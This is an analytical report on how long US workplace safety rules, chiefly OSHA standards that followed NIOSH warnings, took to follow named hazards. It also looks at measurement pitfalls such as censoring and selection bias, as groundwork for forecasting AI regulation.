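# How long binding standards take to follow named technology hazards, and what that implies for forecasting AI rules

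## What counts as a named hazard and a binding standard, and how the lag is measured

Engineers, doctors and safety researchers often describe a technology's dangers in print years before anyone has to act on them. Advice usually follows, and some firms take it. Later a legislature, regulator, insurer or large customer may turn part of the advice into an obligation with a penalty attached, but sometimes nobody does. Many of the warnings and rules for medical devices, computer systems and workplaces are dated, so researchers can measure the time between them. The same measurement is relevant to artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives for managing the risks of general-purpose AI remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

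Legal scholars call law's tendency to fall behind technology the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines it as the "structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change", and credits the idea to work by Marchant and colleagues and by Moses. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lawmakers must then choose between regulating without enough facts and doing nothing. Neither description gives the lag in years, and measuring it first requires some definitions.

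### Named hazards

A named hazard is a danger from a technology that an identifiable body or expert has described in a dated publication. A company's internal memo does not qualify, because outsiders could not have acted on it. A danger that workers talked about for years but nobody wrote down does not qualify either, because the lag must be measured from a specific date. The warning need not come from a government or be accurate about how severe the danger was.

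Many hazards appear in hazard lists, which are published rankings or catalogues, usually periodic. ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, publishes a yearly Top 10 of health technology hazards. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a Top 10 of security risks in web applications and revises it every few years. These lists are not binding. A hospital or software firm can ignore them without penalty, at least until a body with authority over it copies a list into a requirement.

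### Guidance

Guidance is published advice that carries no penalty for those who ignore it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, issues both guidance and binding rules. *OSHA Procedures for Issuing Guidance Were Not Adequate and Mostly Not Followed* (2019), an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, compares the two. OSHA issued 296 guidance documents between October 2013 and March 2016, including fact sheets, compliance guides and hazard alerts. None of these creates a legal obligation, but the auditors noted that an alert about a substance can still change what employers do and cost the substance's suppliers money.

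Rules and guidance also differ in procedure. For a rule, OSHA has to research the problem, document the research and take public comments. The auditors estimated that the preliminary research takes one to three years and the comments six months to two years. For guidance, OSHA can skip the research and give department officials 15 days to comment. The auditors estimated that it can usually finish within a year, though they had usable dates for only a few documents. If OSHA begins with guidance and then decides that it wants a rule, it has to start the rulemaking procedure from the beginning, so work on guidance can add to the lag.

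The line between guidance and binding rules is not always clear in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes two decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington about documents that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued as guidance. The court refused to review a document on mining permits because state authorities could ignore it and the EPA could not base an enforcement action on it. The court did review a document on air-pollution monitoring, despite its standard disclaimer, because the document required state authorities to fill gaps in existing monitoring rules through the permits they issued, and so had legal consequences for companies.

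The law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people from government, industry and non-governmental organisations across eight fields of regulation for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance that is officially optional. Firms that need an agency's approval in advance have a strong reason to do as it suggests, while smaller employers feel much less pressure to follow OSHA's guidance. The wait for a binding standard can therefore overstate the wait for changed behaviour, probably by more for medical devices, many of which need approval before sale, than for small workshops. A penalty is still the better test of whether a standard is binding, because two people who check the same document will usually agree on whether it has one.

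### Five kinds of binding standard

A binding standard is a requirement whose breach carries a penalty. It can be a law, an agency rule, a contract term, or a condition of accreditation or insurance. Only laws and agency rules have to come from government.

People who break a law passed by a legislature risk fines, lawsuits from those they harm or, for some offences, prison. Legislators rarely go into the detail of a single pump or software flaw, and tend to leave that to an agency, which issues rules under the authority the law gives it. In the United States, an agency may not go beyond its statutory authority, though Congress can also order it to deal with a particular subject and set a schedule (Office of the Federal Register, *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process*, 2013). An agency that finds a breach of its rules can typically issue a citation, impose a fine or withdraw a licence.

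A useful count includes only standards aimed at the hazard itself, because some laws are very general. American employers, for example, must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, whether or not OSHA has written a rule about them. If that general duty counted as a binding standard, nearly every serious workplace hazard would have had one as soon as people recognised it, and there would be no lag to measure.

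Accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that an organisation meets its standards. American hospitals can receive payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the large public health-insurance programmes, only if they are certified as meeting federal health and safety conditions. They can get this certification through a state inspection or from a private accreditor that the government has approved. Accreditation is formally voluntary, as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services state in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025), but an accreditor can require more than the law does. One commenter on the application complained that the Joint Commission, a private accreditor of hospitals, requires an hour's difference between fire drills when the national fire code does not. The government replied that the Joint Commission may exceed the federal baseline.

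The penalties escalate. The Joint Commission requires a follow-up survey of any hospital that repeatedly fails to submit its data on time, and may change its accreditation decision if the hospital still does not comply. The accrediting body ACHC (2026) tells its customers that if government inspectors find serious noncompliance, state officials may temporarily take over the accreditor's oversight. According to the Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet*, some states also require accreditation for a licence, so it is not voluntary there.

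A safety requirement in an insurance policy is a binding standard when a breach puts the payout at risk, and is close to guidance when a breach exposes the policyholder only to damages the insurer can't prove. The American legal text *Conditions, Warranties, and Exclusions* gives the basic rule that an insurer can legally refuse to pay if the policyholder breaches a condition. The consequences depend on the type of term, however. *Breach of Warranty and Other Conditions* separates terms whose breach can end the cover from terms whose breach only blocks a claim. For an ordinary condition, the insurer can only sue for damages, and the law firm Cozen O'Connor doubts that this is often worth much, because the insurer may be unable to prove what the breach cost it. *Conditions* records that in Britain, a policyholder who broke a warranty, the strictest kind of term, lost cover automatically and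 permanently until the Insurance Act 2015 softened the rule from August 2016.

Any buyer can write a safety requirement into a contract, and a supplier who breaks it may owe damages or lose the buyer's business. Contract terms bind only those who sign, but a buyer with thousands of suppliers can cover much of an industry this way without public consultation.

### From first report to enforcement

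In the textbook sequence, a hazard goes through eight events: a first report, a listing, guidance, a private requirement, a proposed rule, adoption, effect and enforcement. The later ones belong to rulemaking, the formal procedure by which a government agency proposes, consults on and issues a rule. In the United States, the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or 180 or more on complex subjects. The agency must decide on the evidence in the record, not on the number of comments for and against. It can change the proposal, publish another one or give up. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for more important rules. The agency may also set a separate date by which firms have to comply, and the first penalty for a breach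 can come later still.

In practice, rules skip steps. According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency with good cause, such as an emergency, can issue an interim final rule that binds immediately and take comments afterwards. For routine matters, it can issue a direct final rule without a proposal, but must withdraw the rule if anyone raises a substantive objection. A rule also does not have to wait for a list or guidance. The office says accidents can prompt an agency to begin a rulemaking. A trigger event is a disaster, scandal or attack after which a stalled rule advances or a new rulemaking begins.

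Some hazards go through these stages in a different order, or move backwards. Agencies often write guidance after a rule, to explain it, and an insurer might add a condition only after a law exists. A court can strike down a rule and send the agency back to an earlier stage, even to a new proposal. Congress can also void a rule by a resolution that the president signs, and the agency then can't reissue it in the same form unless Congress approves. A hazard that gained a binding standard and later lost it should be included when measuring how long adoption took, but not when counting protections now in force.

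### Which dates to count from

In an invented example, a researcher first reports a hazard in 2000, and it appears on a hazard list in 2005. An agency proposes a rule in 2012 and adopts it in 2015, and the duties begin in 2017.

| Counting from | Counting to | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, 2012 | Adoption, 2015 | 3 |
| Listing, 2005 | Adoption, 2015 | 10 |
| First report, 2000 | Duties begin, 2017 | 17 |

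For the same hazard, an agency official who wanted to show how fast the agency works could truthfully report a lag of three years, the editors of the list could report ten, and someone the hazard injured in 2016 might well say seventeen. When two published figures for regulatory delay disagree, the first thing to check is which start and end dates each one uses.

The naming date is the day the hazard was first named in the source that starts the count. The adoption date is the day a binding standard became final, and the effective date is the day its duties began to apply. The lag runs from the naming date to the adoption date unless another pair is stated. For the invented hazard, the lag is ten years counted from the list and fifteen counted from the first report, so a lag is hard to interpret without knowing its source.

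*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about AI in robots and other machines, uses a looser end point. It treats a lag as over when there is a new enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory review opens, or funds or other support reach those affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By that test, the lag in the invented example would arguably be over by 2012, with the proposal, although nobody yet had to do anything. Adoption is a stricter end point, and it is easy to date for official rules because the agency has to publish the final text.

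### Hazards that never got a standard

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Finished rules are the most convenient reference class because each leaves an official record with dates. They can show how long successful rules took, but not how often hazards led to rules, because the set leaves out hazards that never did.

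Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time.

Hazard lists can avoid this problem because their editors wrote them before anyone knew which entries would get a standard. Suppose a researcher in 2025 looks up the ten hazards on a list from 2005. Four have received binding standards, after 4, 8, 12 and 16 years, and six have none. A researcher who started from the rulebook would find only those four and report an average lag of ten years. Starting from the list shows that four hazards in ten got a standard within twenty years, and that the median lag is more than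 twenty years.

The six cases are censored because these named hazards still had no binding standard when observation ended, so the researcher knows only a minimum lag for each. Any of them might get a standard in 2026 or never get one. Leaving them out, or recording their lag as exactly twenty years, makes regulators look faster than they were. Statistical methods for censored data can use these minimum lags without treating them as final.

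Censoring distorts recent lists most. A hazard first listed in 2023 either has a short lag or still has no binding standard, so counting only the finished cases from the past few years makes rules seem to come quickly. Most lists of AI hazards are only a few years old.

Hazard lists are biased because their editors tend to pick hazards that have already hurt someone or drawn attention, and those are probably more likely to lead to a rule than hazards too obscure to list. The same hazard can also reappear year after year under slightly different names, so a researcher who records each appearance as a new case will count one failure several times.

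## How long US workplace rules take once work on them has begun

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long OSHA took to finish the 58 significant standards it issued from 1981 to 2010 (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). The average was 7 years and 9 months. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years.

### When the clock started

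GAO searched a legal database for OSHA's final rules, dropped minor and technical amendments, and kept new standards and substantial revisions that OSHA had treated as important or as a priority. For each one, GAO recorded when OSHA first told the public that work had begun, proposed the rule and published the final version. The first public notice could be a request for information or an advance notice in the Federal Register. If OSHA had published neither, GAO used the day the rule first appeared on the agency's twice-yearly agenda of planned rules.

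GAO therefore starts counting when OSHA takes up a hazard, which may be long after someone named it. Its figure covers only the last part of the lag from naming date to adoption date.

OSHA took an average of 93 months to finish a rule once work on it had begun. It spent the first 54 months on meetings with employers and unions, site visits, risk assessments and economic analysis, then published a proposal. The final rule followed 39 months later, so counting only from the proposal leaves out more than half of the time.

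### The distribution behind the average

GAO published the elapsed time for every rule. The text version of the list has 59 rows, but one, a second entry for electrical standards in construction, has no dates. Excluding that row leaves 58 standards, of which 35 cover safety dangers such as falls and unguarded machines, and 23 cover health dangers such as toxic chemicals. Together they took 449.7 years, an average of 7.75 years, or 93 months, which matches GAO's own average.

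The median time for the 58 rules was 7.8 years, and the middle half took between 4.2 and 10.7 years.

| Years since first public notice | Rules finished | Share of the 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 17% |
| 5 | 21 | 36% |
| 10 | 42 | 72% |
| 15 | 53 | 91% |
| 20 | 58 | 100% |

The printed list has at least one error. It gives 4.3 years for the rule on highly hazardous chemicals, but the dates beside it are 5.3 years apart. Correcting this lowers the number of rules finished within five years from 21 to 20, but does not change the median or the middle half.

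GAO saw no clear trend across decades. Standards finished in the 1980s had taken 70 months on average, those finished in the 1990s 118 months, and those finished in the 2000s 91 months. Grouping the same rules by the decade in which work began gives quite different averages.

| Decade | Rules finished in it | Average years taken | Rules begun in it | Average years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | outside the study | – | 11 | 12.8 |
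| 1980s | 24 | 5.8 | 35 | 6.6 |
| 1990s | 23 | 9.8 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 2000s | 10 | 7.6 | 4 | 4.8 |

(The last of the 58, on cranes, began in 2002 and finished in 2010.)

The study does not show that OSHA was slow in the 1970s and quick after 2000, because it selects rules by when they were finished. A rule begun in 1975 and finished in 1978 falls outside the study, so the only rules it includes from the 1970s are the slow ones. A rule begun in 2004 is included only if OSHA finished it by the end of 2010, which is the censoring problem again.

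GAO found that safety standards took about 8 years and 6 months on average and health standards 6 years and 4 months, although several experts had told it that health standards were harder to issue. (The printed list gives a slightly higher safety average, 8.7 years.) GAO thought that part of the gap came from deadlines, because Congress or the courts had set timetables for 6 of the 23 health standards and only 3 of the 35 safety standards. The 1970s backlog looks like a bigger factor. Nine of its eleven rules were safety standards, including those on scaffolds, confined spaces and fall protection. Without the backlog, the averages are 6.9 years for safety and 6.1 for health.

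### Why it takes so long

The officials and experts whom GAO interviewed mostly blamed three things: extra procedure, changing priorities and demanding courts.

Congress and successive presidents have added steps to OSHA's rulemaking since 1980. If a rule would weigh heavily on many small businesses, OSHA must first convene a panel of their representatives, which officials estimated adds about eight months. An industry-wide survey needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and officials said that designing the survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. OMB also reviews the draft rule. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) puts a typical review at roughly two and a half months, which is short compared with the 93 months. Some reviews last much longer. In *Time Takes Its Toll* (2012), Michael Silverstein, who had run Washington State's workplace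 safety programme, complained to the Senate that a proposal on silica dust had been stuck at OMB for over a year.

OSHA's heads typically stay for about three years, and new ones tend to bring new priorities, so work on a rule can stop and restart several times.

Courts require "substantial evidence" for OSHA's rules, a stricter test than the one they apply to most agencies, which is whether a rule is arbitrary. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's new limit for benzene because the agency had not first found that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. Since then OSHA has generally prepared a numerical risk assessment for each health standard. It must also show, industry by industry, that the technology to comply exists and that employers can afford it. To find out, OSHA's staff and contractors visit worksites, usually only where the employer consents.

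John Howard, the director of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, reached a similar view in 2010. In *OSHA Standards-Setting*, he finds that the output of health standards declined from the early 1980s under both parties, so the popular explanation that Republican presidents give OSHA too little support cannot be the only reason. He gives some weight to OSHA's habit of writing very long, complicated standards, partly to survive lawsuits, but he puts most of the blame on the requirements that Congress, presidents and courts have added. He counts one health standard from 2000 through 2008, on hexavalent chromium, which a federal appeals court had ordered. GAO's list has two more from those years, a rule that Congress soon annulled and a revision that Congress had demanded.

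These explanations are plausible, but neither source isolates the effect of any one cause. GAO relied on interviews, and Howard on counts and legal history. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that OSHA attempted fewer rules. It finished 23 standards in the 1990s and 10 in the 2000s, while the average time they took fell.

GAO recommended only that OSHA and NIOSH cooperate more formally, because shared risk assessments could save several months. That is a small part of a process that takes nearly eight years. According to GAO, the two agencies signed an agreement in April 2014.

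### Is OSHA typical?

Since about 1990, many American legal scholars have argued that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have since the 1970s made it so laborious that agencies regulate late or give up.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested whether rulemaking had become slower and harder to complete, using the records of the Department of the Interior, whose agencies manage public land, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes. They chose Interior because it had been writing rules since long before the supposed change, whereas OSHA dates only from the early 1970s. They identified 2,792 proposals from 1950 to 1990 and searched for the final rule that followed each. The department finalised nearly 89% of its proposals up to 1975 and nearly 88% afterwards, but it took longer to do so. Of the proposals that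 became final rules, about 90% did so within a year in the earlier period, against 65% in the later one, when it took about two years for 90% to become final. The Yackees judged the evidence for ossification mixed and fairly weak, and warned against generalising from notorious cases such as OSHA's ergonomics rule.

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that they could still issue many rules fairly quickly. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong's 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found barely any link between OMB review and how long a rulemaking took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012).

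The law professor Richard Pierce, who has long believed in ossification, replied to the Yackees in the same journal issue. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), he objects that they measured time only from the proposal. Wendy Wagner and colleagues had studied 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollution and found an average of four years of work before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce also argues that the thesis has always been limited to controversial, high-stakes rules, of which there are about a hundred a year, so Interior's thousands of mostly routine rules do not test it. He concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large set of high-stakes rules.

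Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, used more than 20 years of the government's regulatory agenda to time "economically significant" rules, broadly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more. Its *Unsafe Delays* (2016) gives an average of 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in the first part of 2016. The group's announcement, *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), gives the long-run average as 2.4 years.

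GAO's list of OSHA rules avoids both of Pierce's objections, because it includes years of work before the proposal and leaves out minor rules. On that list, OSHA is slow even by the standard of expensive federal rules. It took 39 months on average to get from proposal to final rule, while Interior usually took less than a year. The list can't show whether OSHA became slower after the 1970s, because it starts in 1981. Silverstein points out that OSHA adopted its early rules on asbestos, arsenic, lead, cotton dust and coke oven emissions within one to four years. But he picked those from the rules that OSHA finished in the 1970s, which excludes slower ones such as the scaffold rule, which OSHA began in that decade and finished in 1996.

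The dispute matters for forecasting mainly because it affects the choice of reference class. A rule that makes an industry pay to control a hazard, over that industry's objections, is more like OSHA's significant standards than like a change to a national park's rules.

Routine rules dominate the government-wide figures for 2025 and 2026. GAO (2026) puts the yearly output at over 2,000 final rules, many of which never had a proposal. In June 2026 agencies published 340 final rules and 142 proposed ones, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026). FRTracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, a web page that follows the Federal Register, reported in early 2026 that rules took a median of 168 days from proposal to final version, and 206 days on average. Those times come from only 100 rules and leave out all work before the proposal.

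### Deadlines and shortcuts

Congress or a court set timetables for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months, though deadlines may not explain all of this difference.

The deadlines probably account for only part of the saving. For at least three of the nine rules, Congress also excused OSHA from procedural steps such as public comment. A 2000 law on needle injuries gave the agency six months to revise its rule on blood-borne infections and exempted the revision from the usual procedure. OSHA met the deadline, but it had begun work in 1998, so the revision took 2.3 years in all. Legislators may also prefer to set deadlines for hazards on which agreement is already close. In Washington State, Silverstein's programme wrote two rules in twelve months after the legislature required them. One, on hazardous medicines,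 could not go beyond guidelines NIOSH had already published, so the state had much less to work out.

Agencies also miss deadlines. Pierce cites a 1985 study which found that the EPA had met 17% of the Clean Air Act's 328 deadlines for rules. Many proposals to protect an endangered species carry a one-year limit, but Yackee and Yackee found that the Interior Department's Fish and Wildlife Service finalised slightly fewer than 60% of its endangered-species rules within a year, compared with virtually all its other rules. They could not separate the proposals with a deadline from those without one, and the species decisions were probably harder. Still, a date in a statute is weak evidence that the rule will arrive on time. Officials at the federal mine safety agency told GAO that deadlines also push aside work that has none.

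If workers face grave danger, OSHA can also issue an emergency temporary standard that binds at once, but it must replace this with a permanent one within six months. It did so nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of the nine, at least in part. In the asbestos case, OSHA estimated that six months of tighter limits would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths, but the judges found the projection too uncertain. OSHA issued no more emergency standards in the nearly three decades up to GAO's study. Elsewhere in government, agencies can also act quickly when they can point to an obvious crisis. According to GAO, agencies expedited 55 major rules in response to COVID-19 and claimed "good cause" for skipping the normal steps in 41 of them.

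### Two rules that did not last

GAO counted a standard as finished on the day OSHA published it. Two of the 58 later lost all legal force.

The fastest rule on the list took OSHA only 15 months. Issued in 1989, it set or tightened exposure limits for 376 air contaminants. OSHA took the limits from NIOSH and a private association of hygienists and did not do its own risk assessment for each substance. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the old limit left a significant risk and that the new one was feasible. The agency went back to its 1971 limits. It tried again in 1996 with 20 of the substances, but Howard reports that the effort never got past the advisory committee stage.

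The second was the ergonomics rule, on work that injures muscles and joints through lifting or repetitive motion. OSHA gave its first notice in April 1992 and spent most of the decade preparing a proposal. It then sped up, publishing the proposal in November 1999 and the final rule in November 2000. It assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office to the rule, where a new standard usually gets about five, and work on several other standards suffered. On 20 March 2001, four months after OSHA issued the rule, President George W. Bush signed a congressional resolution annulling it. It was the first OSHA standard that Congress had voided in this way. Employers were still bound by their existing general duty, which OSHA has used against ergonomic hazards only occasionally, with mixed results in litigation.

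GAO's average includes the ergonomics rule, which took just over eight years, but the rule is not in force today. OSHA moved both of the rules that later failed from proposal to final version within a year, compared with its average of 39 months, but two cases are too few to show that speed caused the failures.

### What the 58 rules leave out

GAO's start dates can leave out earlier attempts. Its list gives 4.2 years for benzene, counting from July 1983, but OSHA had already lost a Supreme Court case over an earlier version, seven years before the permanent standard of 1987. GAO also repeats OSHA's statement that it had been working on silica since 1997, whereas Silverstein dates the effort from a notice in 1974. Some of the 58 rules revise existing ones, so not every rule was a hazard's first standard. Asbestos appears three times, and ethylene oxide and blood-borne infections twice each.

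The figures also come from one agency in one country. OSHA's statute, as courts have read it, requires the agency to prove feasibility industry by industry and to meet a substantial-evidence test. Even the agency that regulates US mines faces an easier test. A regulator in another country, or a legislature that writes the requirement itself, could be much faster or slower.

The biggest omission from the average is the rules that OSHA never finished. When GAO reported in 2012, OSHA had been working on a beryllium rule since 2000, having never finalized its 1975 proposal. It had also replaced a 1990 proposal on walking surfaces with a new one. Interior's record suggests that around one proposal in eight fails, but that figure excludes ideas dropped before a proposal, during the stage on which OSHA spends most of its time. OSHA can end a rulemaking by ceasing to work on it. Even formal withdrawals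 are hard to trace, because they rarely appear in the Federal Register (Public Citizen study, reported in Common Dreams, 2017), which is where GAO looked for its rules.

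## Official warnings about workplace hazards, followed forward

A search has to start from the warnings to find the rules that OSHA never finished. The 1970 law that gave OSHA the power to issue workplace standards also created NIOSH to recommend them. NIOSH usually does so in a "criteria document", which reviews the research on a hazard, estimates how many workers face it and recommends an exposure limit or other protections. OSHA does not have to act on the recommendation. Like hazard lists, these documents are a good starting point for counting forward, and each has a date.

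NIOSH finished five recommended standards in its first year, covering asbestos, beryllium, carbon monoxide, noise and heat. It hoped to reach 20 to 30 a year. OSHA issued an asbestos rule within months. It added hearing tests and other protections to its existing noise limit in 1981, and adopted a beryllium rule in 2017. OSHA proposed a heat rule in 2024 but has not finished it. It still enforces the carbon monoxide limit it adopted in 1971, before NIOSH had sent it any recommendations.

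### Documents sent and rules issued

The most detailed early record is GAO's *Delays In Setting Workplace Standards For Cancer-Causing And Other Dangerous Substances* (1977), which lists when NIOSH sent each document and what OSHA had done since. Its dates imply that by the end of February 1974 NIOSH had sent 15 documents and OSHA had issued a rule on one of the hazards, asbestos. By 30 September 1976 NIOSH had sent 53 documents and OSHA had issued rules on two of the hazards, asbestos and vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics. OSHA had published proposals on nine of the other 51, on average 26 months after receiving the document, and had finished none of them.

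Later totals are larger but harder to interpret. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reported in *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* that NIOSH had sent OSHA over 100 criteria documents covering about 151 substances, and that OSHA had issued no standard for most of the hazards. An appendix, *Supplemental Information on OSHA and NIOSH*, puts NIOSH's recommendations at 163 substances and work conditions, including ten general categories of harmful agent and five hazardous kinds of work. By June 1984 OSHA had issued ten rules with new exposure limits, plus one on noise and one on labelling dangerous chemicals. NIOSH had written a document or a shorter review on all twelve subjects, so roughly one recommendation in fourteen had led to a rule.

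Lemen, Mazzuckelli and other NIOSH staff later reported, in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, that NIOSH had recommended standards for about 125 individual chemicals and that OSHA had issued new ones for about 26. This more favorable ratio, about one in five, overstates how often a recommendation led to a rule, because the 26 seem to include more than a dozen suspected carcinogens that OSHA had regulated in a single package in January 1974 and for which NIOSH had sent no criteria documents. It is safer to take a fixed set of documents and look up each hazard.

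### The first 53 documents, fifty years on

GAO's 53 documents are the best set for tracking whether and when rules follow official warnings. Their dates are on record, and NIOSH sent the last one in September 1976, so OSHA has had at least fifty years to adopt a rule on each hazard. It has done so for 16 of the 53.

| Hazard | NIOSH document | OSHA rule | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1972 | June 1972 | under 1 |
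| Vinyl chloride | March 1974 | October 1974 | under 1 |
| Benzene | July 1974 | February 1978 | 3.6 |
| Coke oven emissions | February 1973 | October 1976 | 3.7 |
| Cotton dust | September 1974 | June 1978 | 3.8 |
| Arsenic | January 1974 | May 1978 | 4.3 |
| Lead | January 1973 | November 1978 | 5.8 |
| Noise | August 1972 | January 1981 | 8.4 |
| Unlabelled hazardous materials | December 1974 | November 1983 | 8.9 |
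| Cadmium | August 1976 | September 1992 | 16.1 |
| Logging | July 1976 | October 1994 | 18.3 |
| Methylene chloride | March 1976 | January 1997 | 20.8 |
| Hexavalent chromium | December 1975 | February 2006 | 30.2 |
| Chromic acid (same rule) | July 1973 | February 2006 | 32.6 |
| Silica | November 1974 | March 2016 | 41.3 |
| Beryllium | June 1972 | January 2017 | 44.6 |

Of the 53 hazards, six had a rule within five years of the document, nine within ten, eleven within twenty and sixteen within fifty. The median lag for those sixteen is between eight and nine years. The full set has no median lag, because fewer than a third of the hazards had a rule after fifty years.

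For these documents, the yearly adoption rate was about 2% in the first decade and under 0.5% afterwards, where the rate is the chance that a hazard still without a rule gets one in a given year. OSHA could still adopt a rule after ten years, as it did for silica and beryllium, but the odds were poor.

OSHA adopted four of the sixteen in 1978, and no other year in the table has more than one rule. Charles Noble's critical history of OSHA, *Liberalism at Work* (1986), attributes this to politics. From late 1975 to the end of Gerald Ford's presidency, OSHA tried to issue 13 health proposals, including those on arsenic, lead, noise and cotton dust. The White House required a study of each proposal's effect on inflation, and only the coke oven rule got through. President Carter then appointed Eula Bingham, a public health professor, who ran OSHA much more aggressively and issued six major health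 standards in 1978. By that account, the timing of the 1978 rules depended on Carter's election as much as on NIOSH's warnings.

The severity of the hazard also mattered. GAO's list of the 51 hazards waiting in 1976 gives their known or suspected effects, and nine were suspected of causing cancer. OSHA eventually issued rules on five of those nine, and on nine of the other 42. The 37 failures to issue a rule were not equally serious, because several involved much milder harms. The list gives the effect of isopropyl alcohol as irritation of the mucous membranes, and that of zinc oxide as a passing fever and a sore throat.

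### What the count misses

The biggest complication is that OSHA already had limits on many of these substances. In May 1971 it used a temporary power to adopt existing federal and industry standards without rulemaking, including exposure limits for about 400 substances or groups of substances. When NIOSH summarized its recommendations in October 1978, it printed OSHA's current standards beside them. Noble found that all but two of OSHA's major new health rules up to 1984 revised a limit from 1971.

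For most of the chemicals, then, workers already had some legal protection, and the lag in the table is the wait for a stricter or fuller standard. That protection was thin, because the 1971 limits came from data from 1968 or earlier and capped the amount of a substance in the air without requiring medical examinations or safer working methods. In 1974 the two agencies began a project to add such requirements to 387 of the limits, and planned to finish by July 1977. By September 1976 NIOSH had sent recommendations for 203 of them, and GAO found that OSHA had issued none in final form.

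The count is also limited to OSHA rules. In December 2024 the EPA issued rules on three more chemicals in the group: trichloroethylene, tetrachloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. Adding these would raise the total from 16 to 19, and each of the three rules came about fifty years after NIOSH's warning. Several other NIOSH documents concerned pesticides, which the EPA regulates under a separate law. OSHA's 1992 rule on highly hazardous chemicals covers sudden releases of some other chemicals in the group, such as chlorine and phosgene, but not the everyday exposure that NIOSH had described.

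Some rules on the list did not stay in place. The Supreme Court struck down the benzene rule in the table, and OSHA replaced it 13 years after the document. An appeals court struck down the noise rule in 1984 and restored it in 1985. The table leaves out OSHA's 1989 rule on air contaminants, which would have tightened the limits for many of the remaining chemicals, because a court struck it down.

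A rule that follows a document may also have another cause. NIOSH sent its recommendation on vinyl chloride after workers' deaths had made headlines, and OSHA would very likely have acted without it. The date of a document is later than the date the hazard was first named, too, because NIOSH was summarising research that others had already published. NIOSH took an average of 22 months to write each of the 53 documents.

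### Heat

Heat is a clearer case than most chemicals because OSHA had no earlier limit for it. NIOSH sent OSHA its criteria document on hot environments in June 1972, warning of heat stroke and exhaustion. By September 1976, 51 months later, OSHA had not proposed a standard. NIOSH issued revised versions of the document in April 1986 and in 2016.

OSHA began rulemaking on 27 October 2021, when it published an advance notice asking for information, according to OSHA's *Previous Actions*. It published the proposed rule on 30 August 2024. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that the rule would cover about 36 million workers, roughly a third of full-time workers in the country. Employers would have to write a plan for hot conditions, provide water and rest breaks, and let new or returning workers get used to the heat gradually. OSHA extended the original comment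 deadline of 30 December 2024, held hearings in June 2025, and accepted further comments until 30 October 2025.

Three weeks later, on 20 November, Representative Mark Messmer, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to stop the rule. The bill would bar OSHA from finalising the proposal or anything substantially similar, according to Aggregates and Mining Today's *Bill Aimed at Ending OSHA Efforts to Finalize Proposed Heat Rule* (2026).

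OSHA's agenda of 3 July 2026 still included the heat rule, with a supplementary proposal planned by December 2026 and final action in 2027 (Johnson, 2026, *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action*). The proposal had not appeared by October. Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official from 2009 to 2017, expects it to be much weaker than the 2024 version. He also thinks the current administration is highly unlikely to finish any heat standard, since OSHA would have to draft the proposal, get it through White House review, take comments and then write a final rule that needs a second review. Barab has long campaigned for stronger standards, but his list of remaining steps is accurate, and OSHA rarely completes them in a year.

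If OSHA does finish its heat rule in 2027, the rule will have come about 55 years after NIOSH's first document on heat. GAO measures from the first public notice, and by that measure the rule will have taken about six years, making it one of OSHA's faster ones.

In the meantime, California, Colorado, Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada, Oregon and Washington have issued their own heat rules, giving workers there some protection. California adopted its rule for outdoor work in 2005, a lag of 33 years for the state's farmworkers. States can also regulate in stages. Washington's regulators planned public meetings on a possible indoor rule in the autumn of 2026, with a preliminary draft and more meetings in 2027, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Schedules Public Meetings on Possible Indoor Heat Rule for Workers* (2026).

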